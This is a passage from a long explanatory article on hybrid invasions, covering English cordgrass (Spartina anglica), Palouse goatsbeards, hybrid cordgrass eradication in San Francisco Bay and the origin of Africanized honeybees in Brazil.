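3. Five fusions, in which one chromosome became inserted into another, reduced the number to fifteen.
4. The genome doubled again, giving thirty, which *S. maritima* still has.
5. A later rearrangement gave *S. alterniflora* one more.

Two of the competing counts describe this history. In sets of fifteen, each parent has four sets and *S. anglica* has eight. Kuderová and colleagues count back to the original sets of ten, so they give each parent eight and *S. anglica* sixteen. A count of twelve implies a different history. Payet and colleagues support it by comparing *S. anglica* with *Oropetium thomaeum*, a grass with two sets of chromosomes. About 79 percent of the matching *Oropetium* blocks had six counterparts in *S. anglica*, whereas the rival history would produce eight, four from each parent.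 But the team assembled the genome assuming six copies, which may have influenced the pattern. The evidence from the parents looks stronger for now.

The dispute affects how to interpret gene copy numbers in *S. anglica*, because much of the duplication happened millions of years before the two parents crossed at Hythe. The account of the cross is the same either way, since the last doubling copied whatever chromosomes the sterile hybrid had.

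### An almost empty mudflat, and people with plants to spare

When *S. anglica* arrived, perennial plants such as common saltmarsh grass covered the upper marsh, and eelgrass grew lower down. On the mud between them, according to Gray and Benham's volume, the only flowering plants were annual glassworts, often thinly scattered. A tall perennial that could stand regular flooding by seawater had little competition there. Stebbins had argued in 1950 that hybrids succeed where new habitats open up, whereas this habitat was old but had hardly any plants in it.

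The grass also traps sediment, so from the 1920s to the 1960s people planted it widely to protect coasts and turn mud into land. Between 1924 and 1936, Arne Bay in Poole Harbour, on the Dorset coast, alone supplied an estimated 175,000 plant fragments to more than 130 sites around the world. *S. anglica* owes much of its worldwide range to people shipping it, though it is hard to say how far it would have spread by itself. Its seeds float, and it had probably crossed the English Channel to Normandy that way by 1906.

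Cordgrass did not always spread as soon as it was planted. People introduced it to the Conwy estuary in north Wales in the late 1940s, but in 1969 a triangular patch of mud there was still bare, although continuous cordgrass grew on two sides. By 1972 many clumps of almost equal size had appeared on the patch, and six years later the pattern was nearly the same, with few new clumps. The most likely explanation is a single good year for seedlings, more than 20 years after the introduction. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck thought long delays before an invasion might occur because selection needs time to improve a hybrid population. In the Conwy the delay came after the hybrid had formed, and weather, the height of the mud or an unusual crop of seed may be enough to explain it.

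The sterile hybrid still exists, so researchers can compare it with the doubled form to see what doubling added. Both have the same parental genes in the same proportions, so the comparison excludes the effect of the cross. Granse, Wendt and colleagues (2025), in *When Genetic Diversity Is Low*, took three plants of each kind from a German salt marsh and grew cuttings from them in a greenhouse from May to October. They varied the water supply and carbon dioxide level, and measured traits such as stem height, leaf area and root-to-shoot ratio.

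The doubled plants had larger leaf pores and fewer but thicker stems. They adjusted their traits more than the sterile hybrid did when carbon dioxide was high, but they were not consistently more flexible across the treatments. The experiment had only three donor plants of each kind, it used fresh water, and 21 of the 144 potted cuttings died or withered, so it could have missed a real difference in salt marsh conditions. Still, it gives no evidence that doubling made the plant much better at growing. The main gain may simply have been the ability to produce seed. The sterile hybrid can persist where it grows, and people can move it to new places, but it can't spread thousands of seeds on the tide. In Arne Bay only a few sterile hybrids remain, in the upper marsh, and botanists generally believe that *S. anglica* displaced the rest.

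### One genotype, many marshes

Gray and colleagues found that *S. anglica* has almost no genetic variation. All the English and French populations tested share the same main genotype, which is identical to that of *S.* × *townsendii*. The species may descend from a single chromosome doubling or from several doublings of equally uniform hybrids. Planting and clonal growth then multiplied this genotype.

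Sexual reproduction adds little variety either. Chromosomes from each parent species, *S. alterniflora* and *S. maritima*, tend to pair with their own copies, so the two parental sets rarely exchange genes. Kuderová and colleagues saw no exchanges between the sets in the chromosomes they stained. This pattern comes close to the fixed heterozygosity described earlier, and it means that *S. anglica* cannot have succeeded by transgressive segregation in the usual sense.

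Uniformity seems to have had disadvantages for *S. anglica*. In Poole Harbour, the fungus ergot infected 36 percent of cordgrass flower heads in 1983 and more than 85 percent in 1988. Gray and colleagues link this to the dense stands of nearly identical plants. They also think uniformity helps explain why the species has such predictable limits on the shore. A simple model based largely on tides accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in how high and how low it grows. Common saltmarsh grass, an older and far more variable species, grows in a broader range of habitats.

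An experiment that M. I. Hill describes in Gray and Benham's volume complicates this. *S. anglica* arrived on the Dee estuary in 1928–29. Hill collected plants from different heights on the marsh there, propagated them in a greenhouse for a year and then grew them side by side. Flowering stems from the upper marsh averaged 44.8 centimetres and those from the lower marsh 38.9. When Hill transplanted clones between the two zones, they survived and grew better in their home zone.

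So the grass had apparently developed local forms in little more than 50 years, although it appears almost uniform in tests of genetic markers. Markers sample only a small part of the genome and could have missed the relevant genes. Some plants have also lost chromosomes, which may contribute. Another possible cause is epigenetic change, in which chemical marks on DNA alter gene activity without changing the sequence. Populations of *S. anglica* differ a good deal in these marks, but it is unclear whether the marks last long enough to explain Hill's results.

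### What the genome shows about the cross

Payet and colleagues published the first genome sequence of *S. anglica* in July 2026, from a single clump on the Norfolk coast. They identified 91,935 genes and compared the sizes of gene families, groups of genes descended from a common ancestor, with those in five other plants. In *S. anglica*, 149 families had grown and 10 had shrunk. Several of the families that had grown help plants cope with stress. The family that makes sucrose synthase, an enzyme involved in surviving floods and low oxygen, had doubled from five to ten members. A family of proteins that protect other proteins from heat and metals had grown from twelve to eighteen. The researchers conclude that *S. anglica* evolved new ways to tolerate salt marshes.

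The comparison can't show when they evolved, because it included neither parent. The five plants were maize, banana, weeping lovegrass and two grasses from a different branch of *Sporobolus*. Milin and colleagues estimate that this branch separated from the cordgrasses 13 to 26 million years ago. A gene family could have grown at any time since then, and both parents already lived in salt marshes. The cross would also have increased the number of genes without any new evolution. If each parent had five sucrose synthase genes of this kind, a plant with both parental genomes would have ten.

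The researchers did compare *S. anglica* with a parent for one trait, the production of DMSP, a compound that helps cells keep water in salty conditions. Cordgrasses make unusually large amounts of it. *S. anglica* has six copies of *DOX*, a gene needed to make DMSP, and one copy accounts for most of the gene's activity. Next to that copy is a transposable element, a piece of DNA that can insert itself in new places, which contains a distinctive stretch of 55 DNA letters. When the researchers put this stretch in front of a test gene in tobacco leaves, the test gene's activity rose by more than 50 percent, though they caution that a random stretch of the same length might also have worked. The parent *S. alterniflora* has the same element beside its own most active copy of *DOX*, so the simplest explanation is that *S. anglica* inherited it.

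There are signs, though, that the cross changed gene activity. Giraud and colleagues moved both parents, both sterile hybrids and *S. anglica* to one site in Brittany, left them for a month and measured which genes were active in new leaves. They report that 52 percent of gene activity differed from what would be expected from combining the parents. Kuderová and colleagues examined the genes for ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins. Hybrids have copies from both parents, but in *S.* × *townsendii* a median of 99.0 percent of the activity came from the *S. alterniflora* copies, compared with 91.8 percent in *S. anglica*. For these genes, then, the large change came with the cross, and chromosome doubling slightly reduced it.

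None of this shows which changes helped the plant spread. The French hybrid is a useful check because it has the same imbalance in its ribosome genes (99.5 percent, though from only two plants) but has never become a worldwide invader. Payet and colleagues mention a better lead from earlier work on the air channels that carry oxygen to the roots. Flooding affects how these channels form in *S. alterniflora* but apparently not in *S. anglica*. Genomes are now available for both parents and the hybrid species, so researchers could look for a genetic difference behind this, though they would then need to show that it matters in a marsh.

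### The same cross, and the same plant, without success

*S. alterniflora* and *S. maritima* also crossed in southwestern France, where botanists found a sterile hybrid in 1892 and later named it *S.* × *neyrautii*. It is not known to have produced a fertile species. Giraud and colleagues give *S. maritima* as the father of both hybrids, so reversed parental roles, which some botanists had suspected, would not explain the difference. Chance is enough to explain it, because doubling is rare and a sterile plant has to live long enough for it to happen. Botanists who knew only the French cross would have had no reason to think that these two species could produce an invader.

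Introductions of *S. anglica* itself have often failed. In 1967 the ecologist Derek Ranwell counted 44 known introductions from the first half of the twentieth century, 22 of which had failed to establish. The grass survived for a time in the Falkland Islands and then died out. It also failed to spread in San Francisco Bay, where a different cordgrass hybrid later spread.

It has also retreated from places it once dominated. In Holes Bay, an arm of Poole Harbour, cordgrass marsh began to shrink in the late 1920s. By 1981 it covered 80 hectares, less than 40 percent of its 1924 area. The usual explanation is that the plant traps so much mud that water no longer drains properly, the soil loses its oxygen and the roots die. Sediment built up to 1.8 metres deep under some of the harbour's marshes. The navigation channels deepened as the grass spread, then became shallower again as the marshes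 eroded. By 1990 there was little sign that the grass was recolonising the mud it had left.

Gray and Benham's volume compares a 1960s survey, which found about 12,200 hectares of cordgrass in Britain, with updated figures of about 9,900. The area had fallen on the east and south coasts and risen by 40 percent on the west coast, which the plant reached later. Part of the fall in the east may be due to misread old aerial photographs. More recent figures are poor. Natural England could document only 751 hectares in England and considered this a gross underestimate, though it found that the plant's distribution had changed little since 1970.

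In 1963, Chinese researchers introduced to China *S. anglica* that Ranwell had supplied. After extensive planting, it covered more than 36,000 hectares by 1985. The planting then stopped, and by 2007 fewer than 50 hectares were left.

In 1979, China also introduced *S. alterniflora*, the American parent. By one estimate, it covered 260 hectares in 1985 and more than 112,000 in 2000. Payet and colleagues cite 68,000 hectares for 2023. The lower figure may reflect better mapping as well as real losses, but by either figure the parent has spread on a scale that the hybrid species did not sustain. People planted both, so planting alone doesn't explain the difference. The Chinese *S. alterniflora* came from several parts of its American range, and those populations may have mixed, but no cross with another species contributed to its spread.

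In Britain the order is reversed. *S. alterniflora* rarely sets seed there, and by 1990 its typical form survived at only one site, while *S. maritima* had retreated to a few scattered places, mostly in Essex. *S. anglica* clearly does better than both parents in southern England, but clearly does worse than one of them in China. Climate is an obvious possible cause, but comparing marsh areas can't separate its effect from those of tides, soil and management. A common garden experiment with all three plants on both coasts could separate these effects.

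### Goatsbeards on the Palouse

In the early twentieth century, three European goatsbeards (*Tragopogon*) became established in the Palouse, a region of rolling farmland in eastern Washington and northern Idaho. Goatsbeards are relatives of the dandelion with similar but larger seed heads. The three species were *T. dubius*, *T. pratensis* and *T. porrifolius*, the last of which people grow for its edible root, salsify. Each has 12 chromosomes. They tend to grow in different habitats in Europe, but in the towns of the Palouse they grew together on roadsides and vacant lots.

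Marion Ownbey, a botanist at what is now Washington State University, found sterile hybrids between each pair of the three species. In 1949 he also found a few small populations of fertile plants with 24 chromosomes, and in 1950 he described them as two new species. *T. mirus* combines *T. dubius* and *T. porrifolius*, and *T. miscellus* combines *T. dubius* and *T. pratensis*. Neither could have been much more than 20 or 30 years old, because *T. dubius*, the parent they share, had only recently arrived. The third pair, *T. pratensis* and *T. porrifolius*, has no established fertile descendant.

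Later genetic work showed that the doubling had happened repeatedly. *T. miscellus* has two forms, one with short outer florets and one with long ones. Chloroplast DNA, which comes from the mother, shows that *T. pratensis* was the mother of the short-floreted form and *T. dubius* of the long-floreted one, so the cross took place at least once in each direction. Other genetic markers differ from town to town, matching the parents growing nearby. Douglas and Pamela Soltis and their colleagues estimated in the 1990s that *T. miscellus* might have arisen as many as 21 times and *T. mirus* 13 times. Those are upper estimates, since a population can also become distinctive after it forms, but separate origins in several towns are well established.

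Researchers have also recreated both goatsbeard species experimentally, which they had not managed with English cordgrass by 1990. Jennifer Tate and colleagues (2009) crossed the parent species and treated the hybrids with colchicine, a chemical that prevents a dividing cell from separating its copied chromosomes. This produced fertile versions of both species, showing that they could have arisen in the proposed way. The plants also let researchers compare a polyploid in its first generations with wild plants whose ancestors doubled their chromosomes decades ago.

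Wild *T. miscellus* plants often have abnormal chromosomes, about 40 generations after the species formed. Each plant should have two copies of each of six chromosomes from *T. dubius* and two of each of six from *T. pratensis*. Michael Chester and colleagues (2012) stained the chromosomes to tell the parental sets apart. They found that 69 percent of plants had too many or too few copies of at least one chromosome, and that 76 percent had chromosomes made of pieces from both parents. Most of the plants with abnormal copy numbers still had 24 chromosomes in total, because an extra copy from one parent made up for a missing copy from the other, so counting chromosomes would not have revealed the problem.

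This weakens the case that fixed heterozygosity gives allopolyploids an advantage. Some of Chester's plants had four copies of a chromosome from one parent and none of its counterpart from the other, so they had lost the benefit for every gene on it. The same instability also produces variation among plants that selection could act on, and *S. anglica* has little such variation. Nobody has shown that this instability has made the goatsbeards better or worse at spreading.

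### Many origins, little spread

The new goatsbeard *T. miscellus* has grown from a handful of small colonies into a common weed in and around Spokane, and the other new species, *T. mirus*, has spread to more towns in the region. Botanists have reported a few populations further away, for instance in Arizona. Their ranges are still small compared with that of their parent *T. dubius*, which grows across most of the United States and southern Canada. As with cordgrass in China, a parent species is a more successful invader than the new species descended from it.

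Hybridization and chromosome doubling are not enough to make a plant a widespread invader. The new goatsbeards originated many times, from different parental plants and in different towns, but they have not spread as widely as *S. anglica*, which may have originated only once and reached several continents. Repeated origin shows that allopolyploids form readily where suitable parents meet, but not that they will find habitat to spread into. The cordgrass had nearly empty mud to colonize on many coasts, seeds that travel on the tide, and engineers who shipped it around the world for coastal protection. The goatsbeards had no such help from engineers, and they grow on disturbed ground where many other weeds, including their own parents, already do well.

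The comparison has limits. It involves two groups of plants that differ in almost everything, and the goatsbeards have had less time. Known cases are also a biased sample, because botanists notice new species that survive and spread, while most newly doubled plants probably die out before anyone finds them. (Whether polyploids invade more often than other plants is a question for surveys of many species.)

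Two other recent allopolyploids in Britain suggest that the goatsbeards are more typical than the cordgrass. *Mimulus peregrinus*, a monkeyflower descended from two introduced American species, was first described in 2012. It has arisen at least twice, in southern Scotland and in Orkney, but botanists know it from only a few places. The Welsh groundsel, *Senecio cambrensis*, descends from a native groundsel and one introduced from Sicily. It also arose at least twice, in north Wales and in Edinburgh. The Welsh populations have persisted without spreading far, and the Edinburgh ones died out within about 20 years of their discovery.

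## Hybrid cordgrass in San Francisco Bay

The American cordgrass *S. alterniflora*, one of the parents of *S. anglica*, also crossed with a native species in California, where biologists measured the invasion as it happened. In 1973 the US Army Corps of Engineers planted *S. alterniflora* seed from the Atlantic coast along a creek near Hayward, on the eastern side of San Francisco Bay, to stabilise dredged mud. The bay already had a smaller cordgrass, *S. foliosa*, native to the coast of California and Baja California. Within about 30 years, hybrids had spread through much of the central and southern bay. Some arrived as floating seed, and marsh restoration projects planted others.

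### A cross that stayed fertile

In *Hybridization between introduced smooth cordgrass and native California cordgrass*, Daehler and Strong (1997) identified DNA markers specific to each species and used them to detect hybrids. In a greenhouse, they pollinated *S. foliosa* flowers with *S. alterniflora* pollen and got viable seed. The markers confirmed that the seedlings were hybrids. These plants set little seed with their own pollen but were highly fertile with pollen from *S. foliosa*. Daehler and Strong also found vigorous hybrids at two sites in the bay.

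The English hybrid, *S.* × *townsendii*, is almost sterile and produced seed successfully only after its chromosomes doubled. The California hybrids did not need this doubling, most likely because their parents are more closely related. Strong and Ayres (2013), in *Ecological and Evolutionary Misadventures of Spartina*, describe *S. alterniflora* and *S. foliosa* as sister species, and both have 62 chromosomes. Their chromosomes apparently match well enough to pair in a hybrid. The hybrids could therefore cross with each other and with both parents, which produced a hybrid swarm.

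Another introduced cordgrass in the bay, *S. densiflora*, did not form an invasive hybrid lineage. This South American species has 70 chromosomes and also crosses with *S. foliosa*. By 2009, surveyors had found hybrids in 23 of the 32 marshes where the two grew together. The hybrids that botanists examined set no seed, although some tolerated more salt than either parent. They shared a bay and a native parent with the fertile hybrids, so the comparison suggests that fertility mattered a great deal.

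The fertile swarm may have started from only a few first crosses. *Reciprocal hybrid formation of Spartina in San Francisco Bay* (Anttila, King and colleagues, 2000) traced the maternal descent of 36 hybrids through chloroplast DNA. Of these, 26 had the native type, nine had *S. alterniflora* types and one had a type of unknown origin, so the species had crossed in both directions. The 26 plants need not come from 26 separate crosses, because all the descendants of one native mother through the female line inherit her chloroplasts.

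### Pollen, self-fertility and growth

Cordgrass is pollinated by wind, so plants that release a lot of pollen can pollinate many others. Ayres, Zaremba and colleagues (2007), in *Sexual reproduction of cordgrass hybrids*, compared hybrids with the native *S. foliosa* in the bay's marshes over two years. Together, the hybrids produced 400 times as much viable pollen as the native plants. If the wind had mixed this pollen evenly, only about one in 400 viable grains landing on a native flower would have come from another native plant. Wind spreads pollen less evenly than this, but native plants did set hybrid seed. Hybrid seed made up 91 to 98 percent of the seed on the plants in the study.

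This is pollen swamping, a form of the genetic swamping that also threatens some native animals. As hybrids become more common, native plants supply a smaller share of the pollen, which leads to still more hybrids. Ayres, Zaremba and Strong (2004) warned of this in *Extinction of a common native species by hybridization with an invasive congener*.

Swamping becomes powerful only once there are many hybrids, so it doesn't explain how the first few multiplied. They did so partly because a few hybrid genotypes produced most of the seed and pollen. Ayres and her co-authors also found that hybrid seedlings survived and grew at least as well as native ones. They expected selection to favour the most prolific hybrids, making their descendants even more fertile.

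Even a prolific plant needs pollen to set seed, and pollen is scarce on an empty mudflat. In Willapa Bay, in Washington State, isolated *S. alterniflora* plants set less than a tenth as much seed as plants in continuous stands. The same Allee effect can stop a lone sea-rocket from founding a population. In *Self-fertility in invasive cordgrass hybrids*, slides posted in 2017, Sloop, Ayres and Strong argue that some San Francisco hybrids overcame the problem by fertilising themselves. At Robert's Landing, one isolated, highly self-fertile plant was both mother and father to large numbers of seedlings in 2003 and 2004. Daehler and Strong's greenhouse hybrds had low self-fertility, so selection may have favoured self-fertility in later generations.

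*Spatial and temporal genetic structure in a hybrid cordgrass invasion* (Sloop, Ayres and Strong, 2010) compared seedlings and adult plants at 17 variable stretches of DNA. Plants in different parts of the bay still carried the genetic signatures of separate *S. alterniflora* source populations. Floating seed had evidently not mixed the populations completely, and the places where people planted cordgrass still influenced the invasion.

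Once established, a cordgrass plant spreads sideways through underground stems. Strong and Ayres (2005), in *Dynamics and Ecosystem threats of Bidirectional Cordgrass Hybridization in San Francisco Bay*, measured this spread in a common garden experiment at Cogswell Marsh in Hayward. They took 15 genotypes from the marsh, multiplied them from cuttings and planted two copies of each in nine gardens. Three gardens were on open mud below the existing vegetation. The other six were on a higher terrace covered in pickleweed, a low salt-tolerant plant. They mowed the pickleweed in three of those six.

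The cordgrass grew far better on open mud than on the terrace. In the first season, plants on the mud averaged 37 stems and a spread of 53 centimetres, compared with 2.6 stems and 6.6 centimetres on the terrace. The terrace soil became very salty in the dry summer, and pickleweed suppressed growth further. By the end of the second season, 10 of the 12 pure *S. foliosa* plants and five of the six pure *S. alterniflora* plants on the mud had died, while many hybrids were growing vigorously.

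Not all the hybrids did well. One group averaged 41 percent *S. alterniflora* ancestry by its markers and grew about as poorly as the native-like plants, while another averaged 44 percent and was among the better performers. The combination of genes seems to have mattered more than the share from each parent, as expected from transgressive segregation. Sloop and colleagues predicted in *Invasive hybrid cordgrass recruitment dynamics* that a small set of hybrids, which outperformed both parents and the other hybrids, was driving the invasion.

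The garden result is weaker evidence about the parent species than the death counts suggest. The pure plants came from only two genotypes of *S. foliosa* and one of *S. alterniflora*, and the *S. alterniflora* genotype may have been a poor one. Canada geese also grazed the gardens in the second spring and harmed some groups more than others.

Variation in growth rate among clones can make a population's spread accelerate. Suppose half the area is covered by clones that expand by 10 percent a year and half by clones that expand by 50 percent. The total area grows by 30 percent in the first year. After ten years the fast clones occupy about 96 percent of it, and the population's growth rate has risen to 48 percent, even though each clone still expands at its original rate. The spread is faster than exponential until the fast clones have taken over or run out of space.

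It is less clear whether the bay's hybrids spread this way. Ayres, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Spread of exotic cordgrasses and hybrids in the tidal marshes*, combined field surveys with genetic markers to map the invasion. They later reported that *S. alterniflora* and its hybrids covered about 190 hectares, with estimates of the rate of increase ranging from constant to accelerating.

The most vigorous hybrids also grew both lower and higher on the shore than *S. foliosa*, and apparently beyond the range of *S. alterniflora*. The lower limit mattered most because so much bare mud lay below the native cordgrass. But it was difficult for cordgrass to establish there from seed. Strong and Ayres pinned 100 native cordgrass seeds under mesh in each of several plots and removed the mesh when the seeds germinated. Most of the seedlings on the mud disappeared within two weeks, and those on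 the terrace had died by June. Hybrid seedlings might have done better. Seedlings found in searches along the shore were clustered near established clones.

### Would *S. alterniflora* have spread anyway?

The evidence from the bay is unusually good, but nobody can rerun the invasion without the native species. *S. alterniflora* might well have spread over San Francisco's mudflats without hybridizing. It spread through Willapa Bay, where there was no native cordgrass for it to cross with, and it has covered far larger areas in China.

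*Spartina alterniflora* had already spread beyond its original planting sites by the 1980s, before anyone had identified hybrids. A photograph from Daehler's *Variable reproductive output among clones of Spartina alterniflora* shows separate circular clones on a mudflat in the south bay. Some of the plants that botanists then called *S. alterniflora* may have been hybrids, so even the early record is not reliable evidence of how the pure species behaved.

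The genetic surveys establish that hybrids were the main colonists, so hybridization was part of the cause of this invasion, though *S. alterniflora* might also have invaded without hybridizing. Hybridization may have sped up the spread. *S. alterniflora* alone took most of a century to invade Willapa Bay, but the two bays differ in climate, in how often people planted cordgrass, and in how much newly opened marsh they had. A stronger test would grow many *S. alterniflora* genotypes beside many hybrids in several marshes, though few managers would want them planted there.

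### Meadows on the mud

Migrating shorebirds feed on the bay's open mudflats at low tide. Hybrid cordgrass turns the mud into a dense meadow, where the birds can't feed in the same way. The grass's stems slow the water and trap sediment, and its thick roots hold it in place. Tidal channels become shorter and fill in, which can worsen flooding and leave standing water where mosquitoes breed. Heavily invaded marshes also have fewer species and a different community of invertebrates in the mud.

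The bay has lost about 79 percent of its tidal marsh in the past 160 years. The hybrids spread while public agencies were opening old salt ponds to the tide to recover some of it, and these ponds offer sheltered, bare mud at the right height for cordgrass. At Cargill Marsh, which restorers opened to the tide in 1998, hybrids covered 9 of the 21 hectares by 2005.

### Twenty years of eradication

The California State Coastal Conservancy and the US Fish and Wildlife Service set up the Invasive Spartina Project in 2000. They judged eradication possible partly because cordgrass seed lasts less than a year, so the plants cannot regrow from old seed in a cleared marsh. Baywide treatment began in 2005, the year California approved the herbicide imazapyr for use in estuaries. An earlier herbicide, glyphosate, had worked unevenly because it binds to mud on the leaves.

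Crews sprayed the largest stands from helicopters during the first five years. As the stands shrank, the crews switched to airboats and backpack sprayers, guided by biologists who had mapped individual plants. The biologists use genetic tests when they can't tell a hybrid from a native plant by eye.

Most of the figures below come from the *San Francisco Estuary Invasive Spartina Project 2023-2024 Monitoring and Treatment Report* (Rohmer and Kerr, 2025). Net area excludes the gaps between stems, so the plants are scattered over an area larger than the net figure.

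| Year | Net acres | Net hectares |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 (peak) | 805 | 326 |
| 2014 | about 30 | 12 |
| 2022 | 20.7 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
| 2024 | 19.0 | 7.7 |

The area shrank by 96 percent in the first nine years, and progress then slowed sharply. The 2023 rise followed a wet winter, as did the only earlier increase, in 2017. Of the 2024 total, 70 percent (13.3 acres) is a year-old estimate from three untreated sites that surveyors last mapped in 2023. The Invasive Spartina Project's *Spring 2026 Update* (2026) reports a reduction of nearly 98 percent, about the same as in 2024, but gives no new acreage.

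By the time of Rohmer and Kerr's report, the project had received 58.8 million dollars, mostly from the state. In *Invasive Spartina Removal and Tidal Marsh Restoration Project Phase 2* (2025), staff of the San Francisco Bay Restoration Authority recommended up to 4 million dollars more for the two years from July 2025. New infestations keep appearing. The project's *Fall 2025 Update* (2025) reports hybrids in a marsh near Novato where surveyors had never found them, and at least one hybrid patch in a recently opened salt pond in Menlo Park.

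### The bird in the cordgrass

Eradication slowed mainly because of the endangered California Ridgway's rail, which lives in the bay's marshes and hides in tall plants when the highest tides flood everything else. Hybrid cordgrass is taller and denser than the native species, and the rails nest and shelter in it. Rail numbers rose to nearly 1,500 in the mid-2000s. By one estimate, they fell by about half between 2005–2007 and 2008, as spraying removed the hybrids. The greatest losses were in the south bay, where the project had removed the most cordgrass, although rainfall, marsh size and predators also affect the counts.

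In 2011 the Fish and Wildlife Service began restricting treatment, eventually at 11 sites, and the hybrids there recovered. At Fan Marsh, they returned to their original extent after 12 years without treatment. Seed from another restricted site spread the hybrids to the surrounding restored marshes on Bair Island, near Redwood City. In 2022, 87 percent of the remaining invasive cordgrass was in the areas still under restriction.

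In *Optimal approaches for balancing invasive species eradication and endangered species management* (2014), Lampert, Hastings and colleagues modelled how to remove the hybrids without depriving the rails of cover. Herbicide can clear a marsh within a few seasons, but native cordgrass takes much longer to grow back, so rapid removal leaves the birds exposed in the meantime. If managers pursued only eradication or only restoration, the best plan would be to finish as fast as possible. For both goals, the best plan was to treat less intensively over a longer period, at a pace that matched the return of the native plants.

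Fan Marsh shows that removing hybrids slowly has different results from not removing them. Slower removal also delays replanting, for a reason specific to hybrids. Restorers can't safely replant *S. foliosa* while fertile hybrids grow nearby, because hybrid pollen would reach the new plants and they would set hybrid seed. Crews therefore wait until a site is nearly clear to plant native cordgrass. They can sooner plant marsh gumplant, a native shrub that also gives the rails cover. The project has also built small raised islands where rails can shelter at high tide.

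The Fish and Wildlife Service let treatment resume at some restricted sites in 2018 and authorised a phased return to the rest in 2023. Estuary News, a regional publication, reported that at sites where treatment had resumed, invasive cordgrass fell by more than 80 percent while rail counts held steady. In 2025 crews sprayed North Marsh in San Leandro, the largest remaining stand, for the first time since 2010. Biologists counted 715 rails in early 2026 across more than 100 survey areas, up from 633 in the same areas a year earlier. The project is still planning treatment at Arrowhead Marsh and neighbouring New Marsh, so biologists don't yet know how rails there will respond.

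## Africanized honeybees: the spread and what the genomes show

The hybrid cordgrasses of San Francisco Bay mix their two parents in widely varying proportions. The Africanized honeybees of the American tropics are also hybrids, but about five-sixths of their genome comes from one parent, the African subspecies *Apis mellifera scutellata*. African bees would have this ancestry if they had simply absorbed a few European genes as they spread across the continent, but they might also have it if hybridization had caused their success. Distinguishing between these explanations requires both the history of the escape and the genomes of the descendants.

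### Kerr's queens

Honeybees are not native to the Americas. Portuguese, German and Italian bees were brought to Brazil, mostly in the nineteenth century, and did not do especially well there. *Aspectos históricos da abelha africanizada e seus impactos na apicultura brasileira* (Drumond, Santos and colleagues, 2026) puts the country's honey output before the African bees arrived at about 5,000 tonnes a year, and describes diseases that killed many colonies from the 1940s on. Beekeepers were pressing the Ministry of Agriculture for better stock.

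Warwick Kerr, a Brazilian geneticist, travelled through Africa from August to December 1956. The introduction to *Warwick Kerr Answers*, a 1993 interview, says that he intended to study stingless bees and that the minister of agriculture encouraged him to bring back honeybee queens as well. Accounts differ on how many he brought. Kerr said in 1984 that he collected 133 queens and 47 survived, 46 from the Pretoria region of South Africa and one from Tanganyika. The introduction to the interview gives 63, and Time's *Danger from the African Queens*, written nine years after the import, gives 20.

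In 1957, Kerr wrote that he hoped for a "super-race" of bees. Aggressiveness was the only serious fault he had found in the African bees, so he planned to cross them with gentle Italian bees and look in the third and fourth generations for lines that combined African productivity with Italian gentleness. The plan was genetically reasonable, since new combinations of the parents' traits appear mainly after the first hybrid generation (F1).

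According to Kerr, 35 of the queens went into quarantine in a eucalyptus forest near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo. Their hives had screens that let workers through but held back the larger queens. A visitor noticed that the bees were losing a lot of pollen, took the screens off, and told the people in charge ten days later. By then 26 colonies had left.

The 26 queens that escaped had already mated in Africa, according to a paper that Kerr himself co-wrote with Brandeburgo and Goncalves. A queen mates early in life and stores the sperm, so the workers that such a queen produced had African fathers as well as an African mother. Crossing began only when the queens' sons and daughters mated with the European bees around them. The popular version instead says that the escaped bees were already hybrids, the product of a breeding experiment gone wrong. Scientific papers repeat this, including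 *Admixture in Africanized honey bees (Apis mellifera) from Panamá to San Diego* (Zárate, Lima and colleagues, 2022) and *Signals of Ancestry-Specific Selection in Gentle Africanized Honey Bees* (Genetti and Corbett-Detig, 2025).

A smaller second source was the 20 African queens, inseminated by Italian drones (males), that Kerr later acknowledged giving to beekeepers between 1957 and 1960. He said that 15 died naturally and the beekeepers killed the other five. Some people suspect that he gave out many more, but Drumond and colleagues found no record of it. Even those 20 could have spread African genes through their sons, because a drone hatches from an unfertilised egg and has only his mother's genes.

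### From Rio Claro to Texas

The bees reached Panama by 1982, Mexico by 1986 and Texas by 1990. Zárate and colleagues give 1989 for Mexico, so some of these dates are accurate only to within a few years. The southward spread stopped in Argentina in the 1960s or 1970s. The bees are usually said to have advanced 300 to 500 kilometres a year, though Aguilar-Aguilar, Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Dominance of African racial ancestry in honey bee colonies of Mexico*, cite an estimate of 100 to 300. The straight-line distance from Rio Claro to the southern tip of Texas is roughly 7,700 kilometres, or about 230 a year over 33 years. The overland route is longer, and the front presumably moved faster in some years than in others.

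Hardly anyone wanted Africanized bees at first, unlike English cordgrass, which engineers shipped around the world. Lenhart Schirmer, who had 600 hives in southern Brazil in 1967–68, recalled wearing two sets of overalls over his clothes to visit them, and he sold the hives in 1969. Many beekeepers destroyed every swarm they found. Drumond and colleagues conclude that the bees must have spread mainly on their own at first, and that people helped only later, once beekeepers had learned to manage them and began to move hives.

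### What the bees brought with them

A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming. The old queen leaves with part of the workforce to found a new nest, and a daughter takes over the old one. The daughter flies to a place where drones from many colonies gather, and mates with a dozen or more of them.

Africanized colonies go through this cycle faster than European ones. *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry* (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020) lists shorter development times, more frequent swarming and more resources devoted to drones. The bees also prefer to collect pollen, which larvae need for protein, over nectar. This supports rapid breeding where something flowers all year, but it can leave a colony with too little honey to keep warm through winter.

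The extra drones also increase crossing between the two populations. If African colonies supply most of the drones at a mating site, nearby European queens will produce mostly hybrid daughters, much as native cordgrass set hybrid seed when hybrid pollen was abundant.

Resistance to the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* probably helped Africanized bees in the north. The mite spread through Arizona and Texas in the 1990s, and its damage to wild European colonies probably sped up their replacement by Africanized ones. Africanized bees had already crossed the tropics by then, so mite resistance can explain only a late part of the invasion.

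Africanized honeybees are famous for how they defend their colonies. When disturbed, they sting sooner than European colonies, deliver more stings per minute and chase intruders further. It is much less clear that this helped them spread. Defence protects the nest from predators, but workers usually die after stinging a mammal. It is also unclear whether absconding, in which a whole colony abandons its nest, helped them spread. Absconding may help a colony when food runs out or a predator attacks, though it is a nuisance to beekeepers.

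Most of these traits, which people usually credit for the invasion, look African in origin, so hybridization need not have produced them. African subspecies also swarm often and defend their nests strongly, and Kerr complained of the imported bees' temper before their descendants could have mixed much with other bees.

### Two clines at the same latitude

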